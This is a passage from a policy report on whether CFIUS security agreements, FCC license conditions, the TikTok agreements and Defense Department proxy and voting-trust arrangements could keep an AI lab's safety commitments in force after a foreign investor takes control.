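| Notices cleared with an agreement | 16 | 15 |
| Agreements and conditions under monitoring | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |

The monitoring agencies made about one site visit for every three agreements in 2024 and one for every six in 2025. On a visit, officials interview executives and staff, inspect records and test the controls on buildings and computer systems. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to gaps in government funding, which paused the deadlines on CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in total. That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a budget dispute in Congress can halve the rate of inspections in a year.

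The agencies also rely on what companies tell them through regular reports, audits and security officers. Under the 2024 rule, CFIUS can demand information from the parties to check compliance, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). It can also seek information from others, such as banks and service providers.

The system had weaknesses before the funding gaps. According to GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), the number of agreements had nearly quadrupled in a decade, and two agencies did most of the monitoring. CFIUS had no documented process for enforcing agreements or for reviewing whether it still needed them. Officials at some agencies said staffing levels affected their monitoring. Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations. Treasury's CFIUS staff grew from 88 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2023 to 122 in fiscal 2024, according to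 MLex (2026).

### Fines, reopened reviews and forced sales

At the end of 2024, Treasury raised the base maximum fine for a violation from $250,000 to $5 million, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury finalizes rule expanding CFIUS monitoring and enforcement authority* (2024). The maximum for breaching an agreement can be far higher, because CFIUS can instead use the value of the deal or of the violator's stake in the company. If an investor paid $2 billion for a stake in a lab and the stake is now worth $10 billion, the maximum could be $10 billion.

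A company that signed its agreement before December 26, 2024 stays under the penalty rules in force when it signed, not the new maximums, according to Mondaq's *Treasury finalizes rule increasing CFIUS penalties and expanding enforcement powers*.

Actual fines have been much smaller. CFIUS lists nine penalties between 2018 and 2024, totaling up to about $91 million, including T-Mobile's $60 million. It has disclosed none for 2025. For minor or first-time violations, the agencies often send a letter recording the breach, which can count against the company if it commits another.

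In one of the 2024 cases, a company's majority shareholders arranged to remove all its independent directors, a tactic that a new owner might also use to drop a lab's safety commitments. The company had agreed to have a security director and a security committee on its board, and the removals left the security director's post vacant and the committee defunct. CFIUS found that the company had breached its agreement, and the company paid $8.5 million in a settlement that also resolved an investigation into whether it had transferred intellectual property to third parties.

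The agreement in that case did not stop the shareholders from removing the directors, but it gave the government grounds to penalize the company afterwards. A fine of that size would be trivial for a lab that can raise $30 billion in a single round, as Anthropic did. The higher maximums would let CFIUS impose a fine large enough for such a lab's owners to notice, but CFIUS has not yet announced a fine under those maximums.

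In another 2024 case, the parties to an acquisition had agreed to put certain sensitive assets in a protected subsidiary, out of the foreign buyer's reach, but failed to transfer them properly. The buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary, and the parties agreed to an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS could waive if they completed the sale and other remedies.

CFIUS has also enforced a promise of public disclosure. In 2023 it fined a company $990,000 for twice omitting a required statement about its foreign ownership from its website. A required statement about a lab's safety policy would be just as easy to check, but it would show only that the lab had published the policy.

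If fines aren't enough, CFIUS can ask a court to order compliance, agree with the company on a plan to fix the breach, or require it to file its future deals with CFIUS for up to five years. CFIUS can also reopen its review of a cleared deal because of a breach, but only if the monitoring agency certifies that the breach is material and CFIUS finds that no other remedy is adequate. It can also reopen a review if a party gave it false or misleading material information or left out material information.

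These rules make it important to write a commitment into the agreement itself. Suppose a foreign buyer tells CFIUS that it intends to keep a lab's testing program, and means it. Three years later the buyer changes its mind and closes the program. If the agreement doesn't mention testing, the buyer hasn't breached it, and the original statement wasn't false. CFIUS would probably have no grounds to reopen the deal.

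A reopened review can lead the president to order the investor to sell. If the investor refuses, the attorney general can ask a federal court to enforce the order. This can be slow even when CFIUS never cleared the deal. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought the audiovisual equipment maker Jupiter Systems in 2020, and President Trump ordered it to sell in 2025. Suirui did not comply, so the Justice Department sued. Kirkland & Ellis reports that a federal court rejected Suirui's constitutional objections and granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward, but the case was still pending in August 2026. A new owner of a lab could copy its weights or lose most of its safety staff in far less time.

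### What outsiders can learn and challenge

CFIUS filings are confidential, so the public usually can't find out whether an agreement exists. The parties can consent to disclosure, so a lab could agree to make its safety terms public, but they have no general duty to.

Congress has somewhat better access. Party leaders and the heads of certain committees can ask CFIUS for a briefing on a completed case, including whether the company is complying with its agreement. They must keep the information confidential, and they can't order CFIUS to act on it.

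Members of the public can send Treasury a tip about a violation, but the CFIUS law gives them no right to enforce an agreement. If a lab stopped running tests its agreement required, neither its employees nor its users could sue under that law. Only the government could enforce the clause, and it could choose to send a letter or do nothing.

Courts also have a narrow role. They can't review the president's decision to block a deal or the findings behind it. Anyone challenging another action under the CFIUS law must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., where the government can show the judges classified evidence without sharing it with the challenger.

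The leading case, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), gave investors some procedural protection. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. CFIUS ordered it to stop construction, and President Obama then ordered it to sell. The appeals court held that the government had deprived Ralls of its property without due process, because it hadn't shown Ralls the unclassified evidence or given it a chance to respond. The judges did not decide whether the wind farms threatened national security. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

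*Ralls* helps an investor that faces losing its property, but not someone who thinks the government has been too lenient. A person who wanted to challenge the removal of a safety clause would first have to learn about it, then show that it had caused them a specific injury. Even then, a court would have little to review, because the law leaves the decision to end an agreement to CFIUS's "sole discretion".

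### How an agreement ends

A national security agreement stays in force through some changes of ownership. It binds anyone who takes over the parties' obligations, so a foreign owner can't avoid it by transferring its stake to another foreign company. The agreement lasts until it expires under its own terms or CFIUS ends it.

CFIUS and the company can also agree to amend a national security agreement. The monitoring agency has to tell the rest of the committee, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence about any material change, but it doesn't have to tell the public. CFIUS can end the agreement without the company's consent, and a company that wants to be free of it is unlikely to object.

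The law also requires CFIUS to review agreements periodically, and to change or end one "if a threat no longer requires mitigation". If a foreign owner sold a lab to an American company, the foreign threat that justified the lab's agreement would normally be gone. CFIUS would then have to consider ending the agreement, along with any safety clauses in it, even if the new owner was more likely than the old one to drop the lab's testing program.

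CFIUS ended 23 agreements in 2025, or about 10% of the 242 it had been monitoring the year before. At that rate, half of any set of agreements would end within seven years, and only about one in seven would last 20. These estimates are rough because the rate comes from a single year and CFIUS doesn't publish its reasons for ending agreements. Some may have ended because the foreign investor sold its stake. But a lab that wants a commitment to last for decades can't assume that a national security agreement will last that long by default.

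### The move away from open-ended agreements

The Trump administration has made long-term agreements less likely for some investors. In its America First Investment Policy of February 21, 2025, it promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, which include China and Russia. It also stated a general preference for concrete actions that a company can complete within a specific time over permanent and expensive compliance duties.

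A promise to build a secure facility for model weights within a year would fit this preference, but many of the most important safety commitments would not, because they are ongoing. For example, a lab that promised to test every new model before release could never finish carrying out that promise.

The policy's effect so far is unclear. According to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), CFIUS cleared about 15% of notices with mitigation in 2023 and about 8% in 2024, so most of the drop came before the policy. The administration has also accepted lasting obligations when it wanted them. Its 2025 agreement over Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel gives the government continuing rights in the company. An investor from an allied country therefore can't be sure of avoiding a long-term agreement.

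The policy also called for a faster process for investors from allies and partners, which Treasury is trying to create through the Known Investor Program. In a pilot that began in May 2025, some of the most frequent filers completed a longer questionnaire than an ordinary filing requires, so that CFIUS could vet them before their next deal. Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026 and had not finalized the program by August. The program doesn't change which deals CFIUS can review or the legal process for reviewing them.

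Gulf funds could be candidates, since investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices in 2025. This vetting would mainly show whether a fund is independent of China and likely to protect technology. It would show much less about whether the fund would press a lab to shorten its testing. CFIUS may also impose fewer conditions on a trusted investor, which would give it fewer opportunities to write a lab's commitments into an agreement.

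### The case for and against long agreements

The main argument for long agreements is that the risk often lasts as long as the foreign investment. An investor can copy a lab's weights in the tenth year as easily as in the first, and if it knows the limits on its access expire after five years, it can wait. Long monitoring can also benefit investors, because the alternative may be a blocked deal. John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, said in 2020 that "far fewer" deals would clear without effective monitoring, according to *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements*.

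Part of the argument against open-ended agreements is that they take money and staff time. Companies have to pay for security staff, audits and separate computer systems for as long as the agreement lasts. The government has to keep monitoring every agreement it doesn't end, and its inspectors already visit few companies each year. If CFIUS spreads its inspectors over a growing number of old agreements, they will have less time for the most dangerous cases.

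Agreements that last for years also go out of date. The parties to an agreement signed with a lab in 2016 would have had no reason to include tests for whether a language model could find flaws in software, but by 2026 such tests were among the most important a lab could run. The officials who enforce an agreement also may not be the ones who negotiated it, and one commenter on the 2024 rule asked CFIUS to keep a record of how the parties should interpret each agreement after it is signed.

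The case for a long agreement seems stronger for access to model weights than for safety testing. The rule that the investor must not get the weights stays the same even as the models change, inspectors can check compliance, and the risk clearly comes from the foreign owner. A fixed list of safety tests would soon be obsolete, so the agreement would need a way to update it. CFIUS materially modified only four of its agreements in 2025, less than 2% of the total. Companies may not have asked for more changes, but labs release new models every few months, so the monitoring agencies would have to revise a testing clause far more often than they now revise agreements.

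## Telecom and TikTok: how security agreements held up over time

The US government has signed security agreements with telecom companies since the 1990s. Many are public, unlike most CFIUS agreements, so outsiders can compare what the companies promised with what they did. TikTok's proposed agreement is also public. It is the closest case to supervising an AI model, because one of the government's main worries was a machine-learning system that decides what people see.

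### Team Telecom and the threat of losing a license

A company needs authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry phone traffic between the United States and other countries. If foreigners own a large enough share of the applicant, the FCC generally asks for advice from Team Telecom, a group led by the Justice Department that also includes the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense. The group worked informally until a 2020 executive order gave it an official name and deadlines of 120 days for a first review and 90 more for a second if needed.

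Team Telecom can recommend that the FCC grant the license on the condition that the company sign a security agreement or a shorter letter of assurances. The FCC then makes compliance a condition of the license. If the company breaks its promises, the FCC can revoke the license, and the company has to stop providing the service.

An ordinary CFIUS agreement has no such sanction behind it, because a software company doesn't need a license to keep selling software after a foreign investor buys it. CFIUS can fine the company, go to court or reopen the deal, but there is no license to revoke. American AI labs are in the same position, because no federal law requires them to hold a license to train or release a model.

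A license also helps the government keep track of later sales. A buyer, even an American one, generally needs the FCC's approval to take over a licensed carrier, so the government can review the carrier's promises each time. Some European governments relied on special shares instead, as Portugal did with Portugal Telecom.

Revocation, however, cuts off the company's customers, so the FCC would be very unlikely to use it against a national carrier for a late report.

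### Alcatel and Lucent: a merger the government could reopen

In 2006 the French equipment maker Alcatel agreed to merge with Lucent, an American company that owned Bell Labs and did classified work for the US government. President Bush allowed the merger that November, after the companies had agreed to put the most sensitive government work in a separate American subsidiary and to sign a national security agreement. An unusual clause let CFIUS reopen its review, and possibly undo the merger, if the companies materially failed to comply.

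Business groups disliked the clause because CFIUS clearance was supposed to make a deal final. When Congress rewrote the CFIUS law in 2007, it let the committee reopen deals as a last resort, but only over intentional breaches. Congress dropped the intent requirement in 2018. A narrower version of the clause, which officials had negotiated for a single merger, became part of the law governing all deals that CFIUS reviews.

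The government has never publicly used the clause. Alcatel-Lucent sold the protected subsidiary to American investors in 2014, and Nokia took over the rest of the company in 2016. The threat of a reopened review may have made the companies comply, or they may never have wanted to break the agreement. The threat probably became less believable each year, because the companies combined their product lines and cut thousands of jobs, and separating them again would have been slow and expensive. A foreign owner that merged a lab's research teams with its own would gain similar protection against a reopened review.

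### SoftBank and Sprint: a say over suppliers

The Japanese company SoftBank bought 78% of Sprint, then the third-largest US wireless carrier, in July 2013. Its agreement with the US government required Sprint's board to include a government-approved security director. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took the job.

The government also got the right to review and approve certain suppliers of network equipment. Officials were worried about Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer whose equipment was in the network of Clearwire, a wireless company that Sprint was buying. The agreement gave the government a one-time right to make Sprint remove certain Clearwire equipment by the end of 2016.

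These terms were easy to verify. An inspector can visit a cell tower to see who made the equipment and whether it is still there after the removal deadline. A similar clause could help protect a lab's weights, but it would do little to ensure proper testing, because a lab can use approved suppliers and still release a model it has barely tested.

No breach of the SoftBank agreement has become public, but that is weak evidence of compliance because CFIUS doesn't name the companies it fined in 2018 and 2019.

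### T-Mobile and Sprint: a fine made public three years later

T-Mobile, controlled by the German company Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with Sprint. The $23 billion merger closed in April 2020. CFIUS found that from August 2020 to June 2021 the company did too little to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data. The company also failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

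T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's (Insurance Journal, 2024). It said that the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the data never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the matter "in a timely manner". CFIUS disagrees about the timing, and the public can't tell who is right because neither side has published the relevant records.

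CFIUS sent T-Mobile a notice of penalty in 2023 and settled the case for $60 million in 2024. The public learned of the fine that August, more than three years after the last of the failures. Naming T-Mobile broke with the committee's past practice, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). CFIUS was willing to name the company partly because T-Mobile had already disclosed its agreement. The public might therefore not learn of violations by a lab that kept its agreement secret.

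The fine was the largest in CFIUS's history but only about 0.25% of the price of the merger. If T-Mobile's explanation is right, the case shows that a company can break an agreement without meaning to. The risk is greatest just after a takeover, when engineers are combining the companies' computer systems and changing who can use them. A lab's new owner would face the same risk if it moved the model weights onto its own servers.

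### China Telecom Americas: 14 years from promise to revocation

In 2007, China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, gave the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security a letter of assurances. The company promised, among other things, to take all practicable measures to prevent unauthorized access to its US records and to make those records available in response to lawful US requests. The FCC made compliance a condition of the company's license.

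For years the government did little to check whether the company was complying with the letter. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2020 that officials had visited the company only twice since it signed. In April 2020 the agencies recommended revoking the license, and the FCC revoked it in October 2021, giving the company 60 days to stop the licensed services.

The FCC reasoned that China's government could use its ownership to force the company to comply with its requests, and that the company could then monitor, disrupt or misroute American communications. The FCC also found that the company had been untrustworthy in its dealings with officials and had willfully violated two of the letter's five provisions, which required it to protect US records and to notify the agencies about certain applications to the FCC. The FCC concluded that no further agreement would solve the problem.

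The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the decision in 2022. The following year it upheld a similar decision against Pacific Networks, another company under Chinese government control. The court accepted that the government could not "comprehensively monitor compliance" with an agreement or reliably detect a foreign state's secret efforts to evade it.

Revoking the license removed the company from part of the market, but it could not recover any records that had already left the country. The revocation also did not cover the company's data centers and cloud services, which didn't need the license. The sanction was harsher than any penalty T-Mobile faced, but the government used it only after it had stopped trusting the owner to keep any promise.

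### TikTok's draft agreement

TikTok, a short-video app with about 170 million monthly users in the United States, has a parent company, ByteDance, based in China. ByteDance merged a subsidiary with Musical.ly, another video app, in November 2017 and later combined Musical.ly with TikTok. CFIUS didn't receive a formal notice of the merger until May 2020. In August 2020, after CFIUS found no conditions that would resolve its concerns, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets that supported TikTok in the United States. ByteDance sued, and the court paused the case in February 2021 while the Biden administration negotiated. The Congressional Research Service lists the 2020 order among those the government never enforced.

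TikTok submitted its last draft of a national security agreement in August 2022. The draft would have put TikTok's American operations under a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, whose top managers would have needed the government's approval. ByteDance would have remained the ultimate owner. The court record includes the draft and a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) on the law that Congress later passed.

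The draft divided data about American users into three categories:

- "Protected" data, such as passwords and most other personal information, had to stay with the subsidiary, except under limited-access rules.
- "Excepted" data could go to ByteDance. It included certain engineering measurements, some purchase records, and data that video creators had agreed to share.
- "Public" data, such as videos that users had chosen to publish, could also go to ByteDance.

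Oracle, an American cloud company, would have run the platform on its own servers and inspected the source code, including the code that recommends videos to each user. It would have had 180 days to finish its first review. ByteDance would have opened secure centers where Oracle and others could examine the code. The main center had to be in the United States, but supporting centers could be in Australia, Britain, Canada or New Zealand.

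The draft included several terms to keep Oracle independent. TikTok would have paid Oracle but could not dismiss it without the government's written consent. Oracle had to warn the government if it lacked the money to do its job. TikTok and ByteDance could not own any part of Oracle's business that would let them influence its work, or give Oracle a stake in TikTok. An agreement with a lab could use similar terms for an outside evaluator, which would otherwise depend on the lab for future work.

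The draft also contained what TikTok called a "kill switch". The government could order TikTok to suspend the American platform in certain circumstances, for example if the company broke the rules on protected data or used source code that Oracle had not reviewed.

### Why the government turned the draft down

The government rejected the draft after more than two years of talks. According to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), it did so because some American data would still have gone to China and ByteDance's executives would still have had authority over the American business. Officials also expected employees of the new subsidiary to follow orders from the Chinese government if ByteDance pressed them to.

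Officials doubted they could detect violations, because they lacked the staff to monitor such a complicated agreement and could not see what was happening inside ByteDance in China. They also doubted Oracle could review the code adequately, despite its resources. TikTok's software had an estimated two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official, citing Oracle, said a review would take three years. To finish in the draft's 180 days, Oracle would have had to review about 11 million lines a day while ByteDance's engineers kept changing the code.

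Officials argued that even if Oracle could verify every line of code, China could still influence users through TikTok's ordinary commercial features. They also thought the kill switch was too narrow because it covered only specific violations, so the government could not have shut the platform down just because intelligence agencies had become worried about it.

TikTok replied that the draft was workable. It said that Oracle could speed up the review with standard industry methods and that anonymizing data would protect users. It called the kill switch a remedy of unparalleled "magnitude in a CFIUS mitigation agreement". It also voluntarily carried out parts of the plan, including moving the American platform to Oracle's cloud.

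TikTok had a fair point about the evidence, since the government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The government relied instead on ByteDance's conduct elsewhere, including censorship outside China at the Chinese government's demand. The government's evidence on data was stronger. Former employees said that staff had shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could access.

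The court treated the dispute as a question of national security judgment and deferred to the government, without deciding whether Oracle could have carried out its role under the draft agreement. The draft's failure is therefore evidence that officials won't rely on such an agreement with an owner they distrust, but weaker evidence that the same terms would fail with an owner they trust.

### Access is easier to check than steering

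Inspectors could have checked most of the draft's data rules against definite facts, such as where a server was, who had logged in to it, and whether a data field was on the approved list. Oracle would have had to block unexpected connections between ByteDance's systems and certain American servers, and report them within a day of confirming them. These checks could have missed things, and the government thought ByteDance might get around the measures for anonymizing data. But inspectors and the company would at least have agreed on what counted as a violation.

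The recommendation engine was harder to oversee. It collects a pool of possible videos for a user, scores them with machine-learning models and ranks them by their likely appeal. The source code shows how the engine calculates the scores, but the scores also depend on what the models have learned from data. ByteDance could change the rankings by training the models on different data, without changing the code that Oracle had reviewed. Employees can also promote a video by hand, which TikTok calls "heating", or limit how many people see it.

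Suppose someone at ByteDance wanted videos about a protest to reach 5% fewer Americans. The code change might look like one of the many small adjustments engineers make to keep people watching. A reviewer who found it would still have to work out its purpose, which the code might not show.

An AI lab's model would be at least as hard to supervise in this way. Its weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they read source code. A new owner could use a modest amount of extra training to change how the model answers political questions. Inspectors could ask the model thousands of questions before and after each update, but would learn only how it answered those questions.

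Some safety commitments avoid the problem because they concern actions by the lab, such as giving an outside evaluator access to a model. Inspectors would find it much harder to check a promise that the owner would never steer the model for its own purposes.

### The 2024 law and the courts

After rejecting the draft, the Biden administration asked Congress for a law. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024, gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American operations. If it didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting the app. A company that violated this requirement could owe up to $5,000 for each American user who got or kept access to the app as a result, which for 170 million users could in theory total $850 billion.

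The law treats an app as under a foreign adversary's control if people or companies from that country own at least 20% of its operator or can direct the operator in some other way. A sale also had to end any "operational relationship" between TikTok's American business and ByteDance. The House report mentioned cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. But the law let the president decide whether a sale met these conditions.

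TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment and that the draft security agreement could protect the country without restricting speech. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the law, finding compelling reasons to prevent both data collection and covert manipulation by China. The Supreme Court also upheld the law, unanimously, on January 17, 2025, but relied on data collection alone. Data collection was the government's strongest argument and the risk that inspectors could most easily observe. The justices didn't have to decide whether the risk of a manipulated algorithm would have justified the law by itself.

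TikTok briefly went offline in the United States that weekend. President Trump, who took office on January 20, then repeatedly delayed enforcement while his administration negotiated a deal.

### The joint venture of January 2026

TikTok signed the deal in December 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and it closed the following month. TechInformed gives the ownership shares in the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture:

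| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that also invests in frontier labs | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance's share is just below the law's 20% limit. *Abu Dhabi's MGX among top investors in new U.S. TikTok*, published in The Circuit, put the venture's value at about $14 billion and reported that Americans would hold most board seats.

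Fortune (2026) pointed out that, apart from the change in ownership, the new arrangement is largely the same as the old plan. According to the announcement on Silver Lake's website, the venture protects American users' data, reviews source code with Oracle's help, and has the final say on content moderation. It will also retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

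Oracle is now both the security partner that helps check the code and one of the venture's largest owners, an arrangement the 2022 draft would have prohibited. It has a reason to find problems, since a scandal would damage its investment. But it also has a reason to keep quiet about them or approve an update quickly, because a delay could cost the venture money.

ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who opposed the 2024 law as rushed, argues that the law was meant to end this kind of relationship. In a letter to the venture's chief executive, Markey (2026) asked whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would keep supplying updates. Depending on the answer, the venture has to either review every update or maintain a huge system that ByteDance's engineers designed.

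Markey also described how an urgent update could defeat the review. ByteDance could hide a change to the algorithm in a fix for a serious security flaw. The venture could then install the fix at once and risk missing the change, or review it carefully and leave users exposed in the meantime. A lab would face a similar choice if someone found a way around its model's safeguards and its agreement required a long outside review of every update.

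Retraining could reduce ByteDance's influence by changing what the models have learned. But the venture had not explained which models it would retrain, what data it would use or how long the work would take. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how much of ByteDance's earlier training will remain.

The change of owner has led the government to treat TikTok as safer. In July 2026 the Justice Department decided that federal employees could again use the app on government devices, despite a 2022 law against it. A senator called the decision "deeply concerning" (Combs, 2026, *Senator says US DOJ's TikTok decision is 'deeply concerning'*). *Bytedance stories*, by Masnick, Bode and Gellis, includes the objection that the 2022 law should still apply because ByteDance owns 19.9% of the venture.

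Congress has had trouble getting public answers about the TikTok venture. Rozen (2026), in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, reported in July that the venture's security chief, Will Farrell, would appear before the House committee on China in September, and that ByteDance had disclosed few details of the deal. The company later withdrew from a planned appearance by Farrell, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), which relays a report by the American news site of the same name. TikTok's representatives are now due at a public roundtable on December 15, 2026, where the committee plans to ask about China's possible influence over the algorithm.

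## Defense contractors: voting trusts, proxy agreements and security agreements

US officials rejected TikTok's 2022 draft agreement partly because they doubted that a separate American subsidiary could resist ByteDance. But for decades the Defense Department has relied on this kind of separation to let companies from friendly countries own some of the contractors that make American weapons and handle American secrets. The owners must give up part of their control. In the strictest arrangements, US citizens approved by the government vote the owner's shares and sit on the contractor's board. A similar arrangement at an AI lab might protect its safety commitments after a foreign takeover, because the new owner couldn't replace the directors at will.

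### Why foreign ownership blocks a clearance

A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work for the US government. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, manages these clearances for most contractors under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under this rule, a company is considered to be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. As with CFIUS's definition of control, the foreign interest doesn't have to use this power.

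A company under FOCI can't get a clearance until it has adopted measures that satisfy DCSA. A company that already has a clearance must notify DCSA as soon as it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, and propose a way to deal with the foreign control. It can usually keep its clearance while it negotiates with DCSA in good faith. If it won't agree to acceptable measures, DCSA invalidates the clearance. CFIUS may review the same takeover at the same time, but the two processes have separate timetables and aims.

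FOCI rules also cover some relationships that CFIUS can't review. A foreign lender or a large foreign customer can put a company under FOCI without owning any shares, and DCSA can ask the company to change the loan or rely less on foreign income. If a lab with a clearance depended on a Gulf state for much of its revenue, DCSA could treat that as a problem.

The rules are also narrow because they protect only classified information and contracts. A foreign owner that wanted to halve the testing of a lab's public chatbot would not raise a FOCI concern unless the cut affected the lab's classified work.

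### The five arrangements

DCSA chooses among five standard arrangements, listed below from lightest to strictest, based on how much power the foreign owner has.

| Arrangement | Owner's position | Who sits on the board | What the owner may see | Classified work allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | No one representing the owner | Ordinary shareholder information | No special limits |
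| Security control agreement | Can appoint a director, but doesn't control the company | The owner's director and at least one outside director | Business information, but nothing classified | No special limits |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | The owner's directors and a larger number of outside directors | Business information, but nothing classified | The most sensitive categories may need extra approval |
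| Proxy agreement | Controls the company | Proxy holders and directors they choose | Mainly financial information | No special limits |
| Voting trust | Controls the company | Trustees and directors they choose | Mainly financial information | No special limits |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives examples of the two lightest arrangements. If a British investor holds 10% of a contractor's votes and can't appoint a director, a board resolution may be enough. In it, the board formally identifies the investor and certifies that it will keep classified information from them. If a Danish company owns 25% of the contractor and can appoint a director, DCSA may ask for a security control agreement. This requires an outside director who is an American with a security clearance and no previous ties to the contractor or the Danish company.

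A special security agreement is for a company that foreigners effectively own or control. The owner's representatives remain on the board and have a direct say in the business, but the outside directors must outnumber them, according to slides on the website of NDIA, a defense industry association. In DCSA's standard version, the board has three outside directors, one or two American executives with clearances, and one or two directors representing the owner.

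Because the owner keeps this much influence, the company may need a "national interest determination" before it can see the most sensitive information, such as top secret material or nuclear weapons data. DCSA has to find that the company's access is consistent with national security, and other agencies must agree for certain categories of information. A 2018 law exempts some companies with owners in closely allied countries from this requirement.

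A special security agreement would do little to protect a lab's safety policy. The foreign owner's directors couldn't see classified projects, but they could still argue at every board meeting for a smaller testing budget or an earlier release. The outside directors would have the votes to refuse, but their special duties concern national security, so they might see no reason to use them.

Proxy agreements and voting trusts remove the owner's representatives from the board. DCSA describes the two as "substantially identical". The main difference is that under a voting trust the owner transfers legal title to its shares to the trustees, while under a proxy agreement it keeps title and transfers only the voting rights. Lawyers disagree about which is stricter, and a ranking in Corporate Compliance Insights puts the proxy agreement last.

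More than 600 facilities operated under FOCI measures in 2022, according to Holland & Knight (2022), and DCSA was moving from standard terms to terms tailored to each company.

### How trustees and proxy holders get and keep their posts

DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a template for these contracts, requires at least three proxy holders. The foreign owner chooses the first holders, but each needs DCSA's approval. Proxy holders must be US citizens living in the United States, must qualify for a security clearance, and can't have worked for or done business with the company or its owner. They all become directors and can appoint or remove the other directors. The federal rule sets the same basic qualifications for the trustees in a voting trust, who must also join the board.

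The owner can't dismiss a proxy holder over a business disagreement. It can remove one for gross negligence or willful misconduct, after giving DCSA at least 20 days' notice. It can also remove one for violating the agreement, if DCSA approves.

When a post becomes vacant, the remaining proxy holders nominate a successor. The owner can't suggest anyone, but it can veto a nominee without giving a reason. If it vetoes three in a row, the third nominee still gets the post if DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals to DCSA for reasonable cause. This makes it hard for an owner to gradually fill the board with allies.

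The proxy holders negotiate their pay with the owner at the start, and it can't change while they serve. The company pays them, and the company and the owner must cover the proxy holders' legal costs except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. These terms prevent the owner from rewarding a proxy holder for cooperating or punishing one with lawsuits.

### What they must protect

Proxy holders must put the US national interest first. Where the national interest allows, they must also serve the company and its shareholders, and protect the owner's "legitimate economic interests". They can't take instructions from the owner, and must report to DCSA any improper attempt to influence them. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* describes a similar duty for trustees and outside directors, who must act in the company's best interests in a way consistent with national security.

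Neither duty mentions public safety. Suppose a lab's policy requires six months of testing before each release, and its proxy holders are deciding whether to keep it. They could reasonably conclude that testing a model's ability to help with cyberattacks serves the national interest. They would find it harder to justify six months of tests for harm to users' mental health, and the delay could cost the owner a great deal of money. The template lets the owner ask DCSA to remove a proxy holder who fails to protect the owner's economic interests. DCSA could refuse, but defending the policy would still put a proxy holder at greater risk of removal than dropping it.

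The national interest can also conflict with a safety commitment. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in February 2026 to drop limits on military uses of its models, a trustee whose first duty was to the national interest might have thought it right to agree.

The proxy holders and any other directors with clearances form a Government Security Committee, which oversees how the company protects classified and export-controlled information. A security officer advises the committee, and the company can't dismiss that officer without the chairman's consent. The committee must meet with DCSA at least once a year and submit an annual report that describes every breach, including accidental ones.

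### Keeping the company separate from its owner

The template also restricts everyday contact between the company and its owner. A proxy holder must approve business visits in advance, and the company must keep a record of them. The two companies can't share offices and need DCSA's approval to share employees. The company must map its computer networks to show which ones the owner can reach. The owner and its affiliates can't recruit the company's staff without the security committee's approval.

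At a lab, these rules could prevent some of the ways a buyer can weaken safety commitments without voting on them. A foreign parent couldn't merge the lab's research team with its own, or move the safety researchers to its own projects as a buyer might after an ordinary takeover.

The rules would also make a lab much less attractive to buy, because a technology company usually buys a lab so that its own engineers can work with the lab's models and researchers. The federal rule also requires the acquired company to be viable as a business without its owner. A small electronics maker can do that more easily than a lab that needs billions of dollars of computing power. If the parent supplied the computing power, the lab would need approval from its security committee or DCSA, depending on the terms, and might still fail the independence test.

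### The decisions the owner keeps

An owner that gave up every decision would have no way to protect its investment, so proxy agreements and voting trusts reserve certain matters for it. Under the template, the proxy holders need the owner's written approval to:

- sell the company's business or capital assets
- merge, reorganize or dissolve the company
- pledge its assets as security for debt, except to raise working capital or pay for capital improvements
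- file for bankruptcy

The owner can require these reserved actions as well as veto them. If the owner requests one in writing, the proxy holders must take the steps needed to approve it. They must consult the owner so that the action complies with US law, but the template gives them no right to refuse because they think it is a bad idea.

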